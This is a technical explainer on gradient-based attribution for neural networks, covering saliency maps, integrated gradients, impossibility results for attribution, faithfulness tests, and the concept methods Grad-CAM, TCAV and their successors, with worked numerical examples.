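# Gradient-based attribution to concepts and Jacobian matching between networks

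## What the derivative of a score measures

A neural network is a function that takes numbers and returns numbers. An image classifier takes pixel values and returns one number per class. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns one number for every token that could come next. Almost all of these functions are differentiable nearly everywhere, so one can compute the derivative of any output, which is how fast it would change if one input, or one quantity inside the network, changed slightly. People who try to explain networks rely heavily on these derivatives and take a large one as a sign that a feature matters. They have used this interpretation to build a family of *attribution* methods, which assign each feature a number meant to express how much it contributed to the output.

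Engineers can also use these derivatives to compare two networks, by collecting each network's derivatives in a matrix. When they train a small network to imitate a large one, for example, comparing the matrices can help them check whether the small network works like the large one or only gives the same answers. Some engineers also train the small network to match the large one's matrix directly.

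### Gradients, Jacobians and the chain rule

Call the input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, and call the output under study the *score*, $f(x)$. For a classifier the score is usually a *logit*, the raw value for a class before the softmax, which is the last step that turns all the raw values into probabilities. The *gradient* $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of the score's $n$ partial derivatives. Each entry $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score changes as $x_i$ moves and everything else stays put. For a small step $v$ away from $x$,

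$$f(x+v) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot v .$$

The product $\nabla f(x)\cdot v$ is the *directional derivative* of the score along $v$. If $v$ changes a single input, this is that input's partial derivative. But $v$ can point in any direction, and much of the work on concepts is finding a direction that represents something a person would recognise, such as stripes.

Networks come in layers, so one can cut a network in two. The lower part $g$ turns the input into $m$ hidden features, $h = g(x)$, and the upper part $u$ turns those features into the score, so that $f(x) = u(g(x))$. Since $g$ has many outputs, its derivatives fill a table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the *Jacobian* $J_g(x)$, whose entry in row $j$ and column $i$ is $\partial h_j/\partial x_i$. The chain rule joins the two parts:

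$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial u}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla f(x) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla u(h).$$

The score's derivative with respect to the input is a sum over the hidden features. Each term multiplies how strongly the input affects a feature by how strongly that feature affects the score. Both factors are evaluated at this particular $x$, and the Jacobian will generally be different at another input unless the network is linear. The factor $\nabla u(h)$ is useful on its own because it is the score's gradient with respect to the hidden features rather than the pixels or words. Concept activation vectors, which researchers find by separating examples of a concept from other examples, are directions in such a hidden layer.

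Backpropagation computes the derivatives of a score. A forward pass computes the score and stores the value of every unit. The backward pass starts at the score, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, multiplies by the derivatives of the last layer, multiplies the result by the derivatives of the layer below, and so on down to the input. It needs little computation because it carries only a vector from layer to layer, not a whole matrix. One backward pass yields the gradient of one score with respect to every layer it passes through. (Training uses the same procedure, with the weights as the variables and a measure of error as the score. For explanation, the weights stay fixed.) A full Jacobian with $k$ outputs takes $k$ backward passes, which is a lot of computation when $k$ is the size of a language model's vocabulary.

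### From saliency maps to contributions

Ranking inputs by their derivatives is older than the current generation of networks. In the tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) mention applications in medical diagnosis, ecological modelling and predicting which chemicals cause mutations. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from a linear classifier, $w\cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight is a natural measure of how much its pixel matters. Near any given image, a deep network's class score is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights. So they computed this gradient with one backward pass, took absolute values, kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, and displayed the result as a *saliency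 map*. They used logits as scores rather than probabilities, since the probability of one class can also rise because the scores of the others fall.

The maps tended to be brightest on the object. With a colour-segmentation step added, they reached a 46.4% error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, against the winner's 29.9%, although the network had been trained only on image labels, not object positions. This is decent evidence that the gradient contains information about where an object is, but weaker evidence about what the classifier relies on, because if a network recognises a butterfly partly by the leaf underneath it, the map should include the leaf.

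At a more basic level, a gradient measures how a score responds to changes in its inputs, which differs from how much each input contributes to the score. For the linear score $3x_1 + 0.1x_2$ with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 100$, the gradient ranks $x_1$ first, by 3 to 0.1, but $x_1$ contributes nothing to the score and $x_2$ contributes all 10 points. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a car detector, where sensitivity analysis shows what would make an image more or less a car rather than what makes it a car. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same pattern in a regression model, where plain gradients gave features with linear effects a relevance of about one at every data point, regardless of the feature's value.

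The obvious repair is the one that people who work with linear models already use when they multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature. *Gradient times input* does this with the local slope:

$$A_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

When the gradient is multiplied by the input, a feature scores highly only if it is present and the network reacts to it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the gradient alone a "local" attribution, which describes the effect of infinitesimal perturbations, and the product a "global" attribution, which describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline.

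### A feature with a zero gradient that made all the difference

In a linear model, gradient times input is exactly right. In a network it can fail completely, and one very small network is enough to see how. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The function climbs in a straight line from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, and from there on it is flat. Let the input be $x=2$ and let the *baseline*, the input that stands for the feature's absence, be $x'=0$. The score went from 0 to 1, and the only feature there is must be responsible. But at $x=2$ the function is flat. The gradient is 0 and gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$.

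This is usually called *saturation*. The derivative is correct, since raising or lowering $x$ slightly from 2 leaves the score unchanged. The mistake is to infer from this that the feature made no difference to the score.

The example can be split into two steps, from the input $x$ to a hidden feature $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ and from $h$ to the score $1-h$. The score's derivative with respect to $h$ is $-1$ everywhere. At $x=2$, the derivative of $h$ with respect to $x$ is 0, so by the chain rule the score's derivative with respect to $x$ is also 0. The saturation therefore occurs entirely in the first step. Multiplying the slope of $-1$ by the change in $h$ from the baseline ($h=1$) to the input ($h=0$) gives a contribution of $(0-1)\times(-1) = 1$. Plain gradient times input at the hidden layer still gives $0\times(-1)=0$, because the feature's absence raised the score and the product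 is zero whenever $h=0$.

*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, replaces the slope at the input by its average along the straight line from the baseline:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

In the example the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2, and $2 \times 1/2 = 1$.

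This is no accident. As $\alpha$ grows, the score changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, by the chain rule, and integrating a rate of change gives the total change. Hence *completeness*:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

Completeness also gives users a way to check the computation, which in practice replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right answer, and they advise users to add up the attributions and take more points if the total falls short. In the toy example, 20 equally spaced points, ending at the input and with the slope at the kink counted as 0, are too few and give a total of 0.9, while 300 give 0.993.

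The user still has to choose a baseline and a way to split the total among features. With $x'=0.5$ the attribution in the example would be 0.5, and with $x'=1$ it would be 0, so a "contribution" without a stated baseline means very little. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal in it, such as a black image, or a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word), even though no actual text corresponds to such a vector. Completeness does not determine how to split the total among several features. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to $x_1$. Another method, from the economics of cost sharing, switches features from baseline to input one at a time, averages each feature's effect over every order, and assigns each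 feature a half. The popular method SHAP belongs to this family. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

They do give further conditions that single out the straight line, including that a feature the function ignores gets zero, that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions, and that features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal shares. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, each such uniqueness result fixes the class of admissible methods in advance. The axioms show that integrated gradients is a tidy way to divide up a change in score, but not that this division is the one a user needs.

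### When gradient times input adds up exactly

There is one important class of networks in which the cheap method and the expensive one coincide. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each unit (the *bias*), and applies ReLU. Leave out the biases, and doubling the input doubles the output of the first layer, hence of the second, and so on up to the score. In general $f(tx) = t f(x)$ for every $t \ge 0$. Differentiate both sides with respect to $t$ and set $t=1$:

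$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = f(x).$$

So gradient times input sums exactly to the score. This also follows because, as long as the same ReLUs stay active, the network is a linear function $w\cdot x$ with no constant term, and $w$ is the gradient. Scaling the input down towards zero never switches a ReLU on or off, so the gradient is constant along the line from the zero baseline to the input, and its average along that line equals its value at the input.

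In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) applied this to network design. They removed the biases from standard networks, which let them compute integrated gradients for a zero baseline with one backward pass instead of dozens or hundreds. They describe the resulting loss of accuracy as surprisingly small. The proof requires activation and pooling functions that scale with their input, so it covers ReLU but not the sigmoid.

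If the network has biases, the sum leaves out their contribution. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, correct this for ReLU networks by adding each bias multiplied by the score's derivative with respect to that bias. In the saturated example, the function is constant at 1 to the right of $x=1$, so the input term is 0 and the bias terms account for the entire score. Biases can also matter in real networks. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites a network that classified more than 30% of test images correctly on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes, from its bias term alone.

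### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that completeness does not guarantee the quality of an attribution for a common purpose, although many users have assumed that it does.

The toy example shows the main idea of the proof. With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(2)-f(0)$. Integrated gradients therefore gives 1 for any function that is 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=2$, whatever its slope at $x=2$. The saturated function above is flat there, the straight line $x/2$ is rising, and a function that climbs from 0 to 2 at $x=1$ and then follows $3-x$ is falling. A user who knows only the attribution cannot tell whether increasing the feature would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

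The theorem makes this general. Fix an input $x$, a feature $j$, a baseline (a single point or a distribution of inputs), and an interval of radius $\delta$ around $x_j$. Choose any two ways $g_0$ and $g_1$ in which the score might depend on feature $j$ inside that interval, say rising and falling. A user sees the attributions for an unknown network and has to decide which behaviour it has, by any rule at all, including a rule that flips coins. Let $p_0$ be the user's worst-case probability of being right over all the networks that behave like $g_0$, and $p_1$ the same for $g_1$. Then for every attribution method that is complete and linear,

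$$p_0 + p_1 \le 1,$$

and someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin already achieves $p_0+p_1=1$. *Linear* here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends on its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around $x$ and that the baseline puts some weight outside the interval in question. It also assumes that the class of possible networks includes functions that follow $g_0$ or $g_1$ inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it, which ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy. Under these assumptions, one can change a function somewhere between $x$ and the baseline to give its attribution any value, without affecting its behaviour near $x$.

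This is a worst-case result over all networks in the class, so attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved a feature by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether attributions could predict the direction of its effect, or whether it had a sizeable effect at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients did clearly better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images, where each pixel counted as a feature, no method did much better than chance. The experiments are small by current standards, but they are evidence that the problem also affects trained networks.

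Several things survive. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently small interval the gradient identifies perfectly whether the score is sensitive to a feature. Linear models escape too, since the class is too poor for the construction. So does brute force: run the network on many altered inputs and look. For ten features and a network whose output cannot change faster than its input, they calculate that roughly 20,000 evaluations suffice to detect over 90% of the relevant sensitivities without false alarms. And completeness itself remains true. If the question is how to divide up the difference from a baseline, integrated gradients still divides it; the theorem is about using the shares to predict what happens near $x$. (A preprint with a similar name, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), is about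 something else, namely rankings of strongly correlated features.)

### What it takes for an explanation to be faithful

An attribution, or a simpler function that stands in for a network, should be *faithful*. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and say it must be kept separate from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Highlighting the object in an image therefore doesn't make a saliency map faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the network loses something, so one can always find a counterexample.

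An attribution can also be faithful to a network but misleading about the world. Suppose one measurement is a signal plus noise and a second is the noise alone. The best linear predictor of the signal subtracts the second from the first, so the second gets a weight of $-1$ although it is unrelated to the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP for giving importance to such "suppressor" variables. That criticism seems right when the methods are used for scientific discovery, but the $-1$ correctly describes what the predictor computes.

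No one can inspect a "reasoning process" directly, so researchers test for its consequences. The simplest test, which applies to stand-ins, is **agreement of outputs**: run both functions on the same inputs and compare the results. It is a weak test of anything involving slopes. Add $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function and no output moves by more than 0.01, while the derivative moves by as much as 10. Attributions for real networks can drift apart in a similar way. In a study of electrocardiogram classifiers, *Signal or noise?* reports that networks with different random starting points all performed well, yet their attribution maps correlated at only 0.52 on average. (These networks were similarly accurate, which is less than computing the same function, so the drift need not be the attribution method's fault.)

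**Agreement of derivatives** compares the gradients or Jacobians of the two functions at the same inputs. It detects the ripple that a comparison of outputs misses, but it can't distinguish two functions that differ by a constant, because their derivatives are identical. It also covers only small changes around each input. A stand-in that matched the saturated function's slope at $x=2$ could have any value or slope at $x=0$.

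The remaining test is **agreement with the effects of ablation**. One removes a feature or replaces it with a baseline value, reruns the network, and checks whether the score changes as the explanation implies. This test applies to attributions as well as to stand-ins, and it involves changes of a realistic size. However, the altered input may resemble nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms partly because a drop in the score after pixels are scrambled may only show that the network handles unfamiliar images badly. In the running example, changing $x$ from 2 to 0 lowers the score by 1, which matches integrated gradients but not gradient times input. Changing $x$ from 2 to 1.9 leaves the score the same, as the gradient implies.

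## Grad-CAM and TCAV: derivatives at a hidden layer of an image classifier

Single pixels are a poor unit for explaining an image classifier's output. Few people want to know how the zebra score would change if one pixel were slightly bluer, and in tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, attributions to single pixels predicted very little. The backward pass can instead stop at hidden features that respond to textures, parts of objects or whole objects. Two methods from around 2017 made this popular. Grad-CAM uses the hidden gradient to draw a heatmap, and TCAV uses it to test a concept that the user has picked. People still build on both methods and argue about them.

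### Grad-CAM: a heatmap from averaged derivatives

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, is for convolutional networks. A layer in such a network slides many small filters across the image, and the responses of one filter form a grid called a *feature map*. One map might respond to fur and another to wheels. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, let each map have $Z$ positions, and let $f$ be the logit of the class under study. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the score over each map and uses the averages as weights:

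$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The ReLU sets negative weighted sums to zero, and Grad-CAM then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. At the last convolutional layer the grid is often only 7 by 7, so the result is a blurry patch.

Grad-CAM is close to gradient times input at a hidden layer, and the two are the same in one common design. In that design, the network averages each final feature map over its $Z$ positions and computes the logit as a weighted sum of these averages, with weights $w_k$, plus a bias. The derivative of the logit with respect to feature map $k$ is then $w_k/Z$ at every position, so Grad-CAM's averaging of the derivatives changes nothing, and the heatmap before the ReLU sums to the logit minus the bias.

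Elsewhere the averaging can lose information. For example, in a network whose output depends on spatial arrangement, the score for a single feature map with two positions might be the left value minus the right value. If the values are 3 and 1, the score is 2. The derivatives are $+1$ and $-1$, so their average is 0 and the heatmap is blank. Gradient times input without the averaging would give 3 and $-1$, the correct contributions to the score.

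Even a good heatmap shows only which parts of an image mattered. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a golf ball. The heatmap highlights the ball, but the dimples and the round shape are in the same place, so the map can't show which of them mattered. On a picture of a bear, Grad-CAM highlighted the head and feet, although the paper's own concept-based method rated fur as highly significant.

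Knowing which parts of an image influenced a classifier sometimes helps people predict its answers. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) proposes a concept-based explanation method and compares it with Grad-CAM in a user study. Participants saw images with a classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and then predicted its answers on new images. For a husky-versus-wolf classifier with a hidden bias, they were right 62.9% of the time in the last session without explanations, 84.1% with Grad-CAM maps and 95.5% with CRAFT. The differences were smaller for a leaf classifier, at 78.6%, 82.4% and 85.5%. Neither method helped with a classifier that confused two species of fox, where participants scored 58.8% without explanations, 54.1% with Grad-CAM and 49.4% with CRAFT.

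### TCAV: testing a concept the user chose

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which tests whether a class score is sensitive to a concept such as stripes. The concept need not be one of the network's classes.

The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), $v$, is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

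Now take the zebra pictures. For each one, the user computes the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the hidden layer and takes its dot product with the CAV. In the notation used earlier, where $u$ is the upper part of the network and $h$ the hidden activations,

$$S(x) = \nabla u(h)\cdot v .$$

$S(x)$ is the directional derivative of the zebra logit along the concept, which measures how fast the logit rises as the activations move towards "striped". The TCAV score for the class is the share of its images for which $S(x)$ is positive.

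Suppose the layer has two units, the gradient for some zebra picture is $(0.2, -0.1)$, and the CAV is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Then

$$S = 0.2\times 0.6 + (-0.1)\times 0.8 = 0.12 - 0.08 = 0.04 .$$

The result is positive, so this picture counts towards the score. If the gradient were 100 times larger, the sensitivity $S$ would be 4, but the picture would still count only once and the TCAV score wouldn't change. The score can therefore be high even when the average sensitivity is negative. If 90 zebra images have a sensitivity of 0.04 and 10 have a sensitivity of $-4$, the TCAV score is 0.9, but the average sensitivity is about $-0.36$.

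A linear classifier will find some boundary between any two sets of pictures, including two random ones, so a CAV can be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard concepts whose average score does not differ from 0.5 in a two-sided t-test. In the image classifier GoogLeNet, this removed a spurious result in which dots seemed to matter for zebras at one layer. The test helps rule out flukes, but a concept can pass it with only a small effect. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs would pass easily.

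For many of their results, Kim and colleagues use a *relative* CAV, which separates stripes, for example, from dots and meshes instead of from random pictures. This lets them test whether stripes matter more than other textures, which is often the better test because CAVs for related concepts tend to point in similar directions.

### What Kim and colleagues found

In GoogLeNet and a second classifier, Inception V3, many concepts mattered where one would hope, such as red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Other results were less welcome. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and ping-pong balls were associated with a particular race. For "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts tested. This fits an earlier finding that images generated to excite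 a dumbbell neuron contained an arm.

These examples are persuasive partly because they match what we already believe, so Kim and colleagues also built a case where they could check the answer. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each image. In one training set the caption always named the right class. In the others they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. They trained four networks, one on each training set, and tested them on pictures with no captions. Accuracy would stay high if a network had been using the picture and fall if it had been relying on the caption. For the CAVs, they used each class's images as examples of the image concept, and captions with all the other pixels shuffled as examples of the caption concept.

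For cabs, all four networks did well without captions, and all had high TCAV scores for the image concept. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions got noisier, and so did the TCAV score for the image concept. This is the best evidence in the paper, but it comes from only three classes and four small experiments. The check is also approximate, because a network that could use either the image or the caption would do well without captions too.

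They then showed 50 people online saliency maps from the same networks, made with integrated gradients and one other method, and asked them to rate how important the image and the caption were to the network. People identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Nobody in the study saw TCAV results, so it doesn't show whether people would read TCAV scores well.

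The last application of TCAV was to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. At grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors look for and a low score to an irrelevant one. At grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that belongs to a more severe grade. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and its sensitivity to this sign is a plausible cause. A doctor consulted for the study said she would want to tell the model to put less weight on the sign.

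### Counting signs

De Santis and colleagues addressed the fact that TCAV ignores the size of the derivatives, using an experiment much like the one with captions. They trained five small networks on images of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Depending on the network, 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images carried a tag, which was a "C", "T" or "Z" in a coloured square at a random place. They then tested the networks on 200 wrongly tagged images per class, such as taxis with a "Z". The further accuracy fell, the more the network must have relied on the tag.

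TCAV gave sensible scores for the network trained without tags. It gave high scores to both the objects and the tags for the other four networks, even though their drops in accuracy varied a lot. The scores showed that a network had linked a tag to a class, but not whether it relied mainly on the tag.

Part of this failure may come from the choice of layer. Their networks end in a pooling layer that averages each feature map. If the layers after it are linear, as they usually are, the gradient at the last convolutional layer is the same for every image. $S(x)$ is then the same too, so the TCAV score for any given CAV can only be 0 or 1. De Santis and colleagues measured their own attributions at that layer. If they measured TCAV there as well, its scores could not have taken intermediate values.

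Their alternative, Visual-TCAV, keeps the size. It averages the CAV over positions to get one number per feature map, and uses these numbers as weights to draw a map of where the concept appears. This is the Grad-CAM formula with the CAV in place of the averaged gradient. Visual-TCAV then computes integrated gradients of the class logit with respect to the feature maps, keeps the positive part, weights it by the CAV, and sums the values inside the concept's map. In the tag experiment, these attributions followed the changes in accuracy. On a real photograph of an ox that a standard network had labelled "dalmatian", the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit.

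The zebra class in the tag experiment shows a limit of Visual-TCAV. The network trained only on tagged pictures classified any picture without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". Visual-TCAV correctly attributed almost nothing to the "Z". But it could not show that the absence of the other two tags caused the prediction, because it keeps only positive contributions from concepts that are present.

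In a revision of the paper from 2025 or later, De Santis and colleagues also prompted the language model GPT-5 to identify from explanations whether the object or the tag mattered more. It was right 98.33% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 71.67% with Grad-CAM and 65.83% with integrated gradients. They take this to confirm the earlier study with people. I would discount this result, or at least the size of the gap, because Visual-TCAV supplied a number for each concept and the heatmaps from the other two methods did not.

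"Can't tell" answers, which made up 15% of Grad-CAM's total, also count as errors in its figure. When GPT-5 did choose, it was right about 84% of the time.

A better check is to remove the concept and measure how the class logit changes. De Santis and colleagues did this for 49 concept-class pairs, gradually removing the part of the activations that lies along the CAV. Removing the concepts that Visual-TCAV ranked highest lowered the logit most. The ranking by attribution matched the ranking by logit drop perfectly in three of four networks, with a correlation of 0.75 in the fourth. However, the same CAV defines both the attribution and the removal, so the rankings would still agree even if the CAV represented something other than its label.

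### Whose stripes?

Whether a CAV represents its label depends on the example pictures used to compute it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. The vector reflected what the example photographs had in common, including suits.

In the two-unit example, turning the CAV by a little over 10 degrees would make the sensitivity negative, so small errors in the vector can matter. De Santis and colleagues measured how much their own attributions depend on the sample. When they cut the example sets for "striped" and "steeple" from 120 and 75 pictures to 30, the attributions moved by less than 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mixing 30 random pictures into 30 good ones raised the attributions only slightly. These results suggest that small or sloppy samples do little harm, but they cover only two concepts in one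 layer of one network, and they don't test a consistently biased sample, such as a set of CEOs who all wear suits. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) still lists human bias in labelled concept sets as a basic weakness of methods like TCAV.

The sign of the sensitivity can also depend on how the CAV is computed. If one hidden unit contains the concept plus noise and a second, a suppressor variable, contains only the same noise, a linear classifier gives a CAV in the direction $(1,-1)$. But adding the concept to a picture changes only the first unit, so the activations move in the direction $(1,0)$. With a gradient of $(0.2, 0.3)$, the sensitivity is negative along the classifier's CAV and positive along the direction in which the activations actually move.

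Subtracting the average activation of the random pictures from that of the concept pictures gives $(1,0)$, the right answer here. De Santis and colleagues use this difference of means instead of a classifier, citing a 2019 thesis that found it more consistent. They note that a method published by Pahde and colleagues in 2025 is mathematically equivalent. All of these versions of TCAV assume that a concept is a single straight direction, an assumption that Concept Gradient drops.

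### Measured effects in text

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) tested concept methods against effects they could measure. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that only one thing changed, such as the quality of the food. This gave 15,089 texts. They trained language models to predict a review's star rating, ran them on the original and rewritten reviews, and took the difference in outputs as the true effect of the concept. For BERT, a language model from 2018, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.9 stars on average.

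Their version of TCAV keeps the size of the derivative, returning $\nabla u(h)\cdot v$ for each possible rating. The objection about counting signs therefore does not apply, but the method still did badly. The table gives the errors (lower is better) for BERT. The error in direction is 0 for a perfect answer and about 1 for a random one.

| Method | Direction, five ratings | Size, five ratings | Direction, two classes | Size, two classes |
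|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| INLP (removes the concept) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Another real review with the wanted properties | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

TCAV predicts the direction of an effect no better than chance. Abraham and colleagues leave the reason open, but much of it seems to follow from their set-up, which didn't specify to TCAV whether the food was getting better or worse. Those two changes have opposite effects, but the derivative along "food" is much the same for both. A prediction that is right for one change is therefore wrong for the other, and the error averages 1 over equal numbers of each.

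INLP didn't know the direction of the change either, and it did much better on BERT. It removes the information about food from the hidden layer and compares the outputs before and after. For a review that praises the food, removal lowers the rating, and for a review that complains about it, removal raises the rating. So its answer depends on what the review currently says. A bare derivative lacks this, because it measures sensitivity and not contribution. (INLP is no cure-all. On GPT-2 its error in direction was also 1.00.)

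TCAV's one good result, on size with two classes, probably came from predicting almost no effect. Its overall error there was 0.31, almost the same as its error in size, and two vectors that point in unrelated directions can only produce such close numbers if one of them is nearly zero. Predicting almost no effect is a decent guess when many edits don't change a two-class verdict. A CAV of length 1 contains no information about how far a real change from bad food to good food moves the activations, so there was little reason to expect TCAV to get the size right.

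### Where gradient times input is exact

Gradient times input works for concepts too, with the amount of the concept that is present as the input. Kim and colleagues had themselves remarked that one could use a measure that takes size into account. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, turned this into a general scheme. Write the hidden activations as a sum of concept vectors, each with a coefficient:

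$$h \approx c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \dots + c_m v_m .$$

An algorithm finds the vectors, so nobody has to collect examples, but someone still has to interpret each vector. The coefficients are the inputs to the rest of the network, so any attribution method will work on them. Fel and colleagues show that at the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits, gradient times input, integrated gradients and two masking methods all achieve the highest possible score on three standard tests of faithfulness.

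The reason is that only a linear step remains. If the logit is $w\cdot h + b$, then

$$f = b + \sum_j c_j\,(w\cdot v_j).$$

The derivative of the logit with respect to $c_j$ is $w\cdot v_j$, which is TCAV's sensitivity and does not depend on the other coefficients. Multiplying it by $c_j$ gives the exact amount that the concept adds to the logit, which is how much the logit falls if $c_j$ is set to zero.

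The results of all three tests follow from this when the contributions simply add up. The *deletion* test removes concepts in order of importance and checks how fast the score falls, and removing the largest contribution first gives the fastest fall. The *insertion* test adds concepts in the same order, which gives the fastest rise. The third test, $\mu$Fidelity, removes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in the score with the sum of their attributions, which are equal in this case. In an earlier layer, concepts can interact and ReLUs can switch on and off, so the derivative with respect to one concept depends on the others and the argument fails.

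With the earlier numbers, let $w = (0.2,-0.1)$ and give the stripes vector $(0.6,0.8)$ a coefficient of 50. Stripes then add $50\times 0.04 = 2$ to the logit. A second concept with the vector $(1,0)$ and a coefficient of 2 adds $2\times 0.2 = 0.4$. TCAV gives both concepts the maximum score of 1. The derivative alone ranks the second concept first, with 0.2 against 0.04 for stripes. Only the product of the coefficient and the derivative ranks them correctly.

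The guarantee covers only the concepts that have been found. Fel and colleagues measured how well different algorithms reconstruct the penultimate-layer activations of three image classifiers. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative amounts of a concept and tends to give vectors that people can interpret, had a relative error between 0.57 and 0.75, where 0 would be perfect. Much of the activation was therefore left over, and anything this remainder adds to the logit is not attributed to any concept.

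### Are derivatives the problem?

Fel and colleagues had argued in *CRAFT*, a year earlier, that TCAV's trouble lies in the derivatives. Gradients in large networks are noisy, and they get noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output. CRAFT finds concepts with NMF and then measures importance without any gradient. It multiplies each coefficient by a random number $M_j$ between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network, and records how much the output $Y$ varies. The importance of concept $j$ is its *total Sobol index*, the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if every other concept were fixed:

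$$S^T_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{all } M_i \text{ with } i\neq j)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the logit faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores, and adding them back in Sobol order raised it faster.

The result is credible, but it doesn't establish that derivatives are to blame. At the penultimate layer, if concept $j$ contributes $a_j = c_j (w\cdot v_j)$ to the logit of an image, its share of the variance under the random factors is $a_j^2/\sum_i a_i^2$. Ranking concepts by the Sobol index, which uses no derivatives, therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the absolute value of gradient times input, which does use them. TCAV does worse than both at this layer because it discards the magnitude. The Sobol index discards the sign, so it can't distinguish a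 concept that supports the class from one that counts against it. The noise may well matter in earlier layers, but showing that would require comparing Sobol indices with gradient times input rather than with TCAV.

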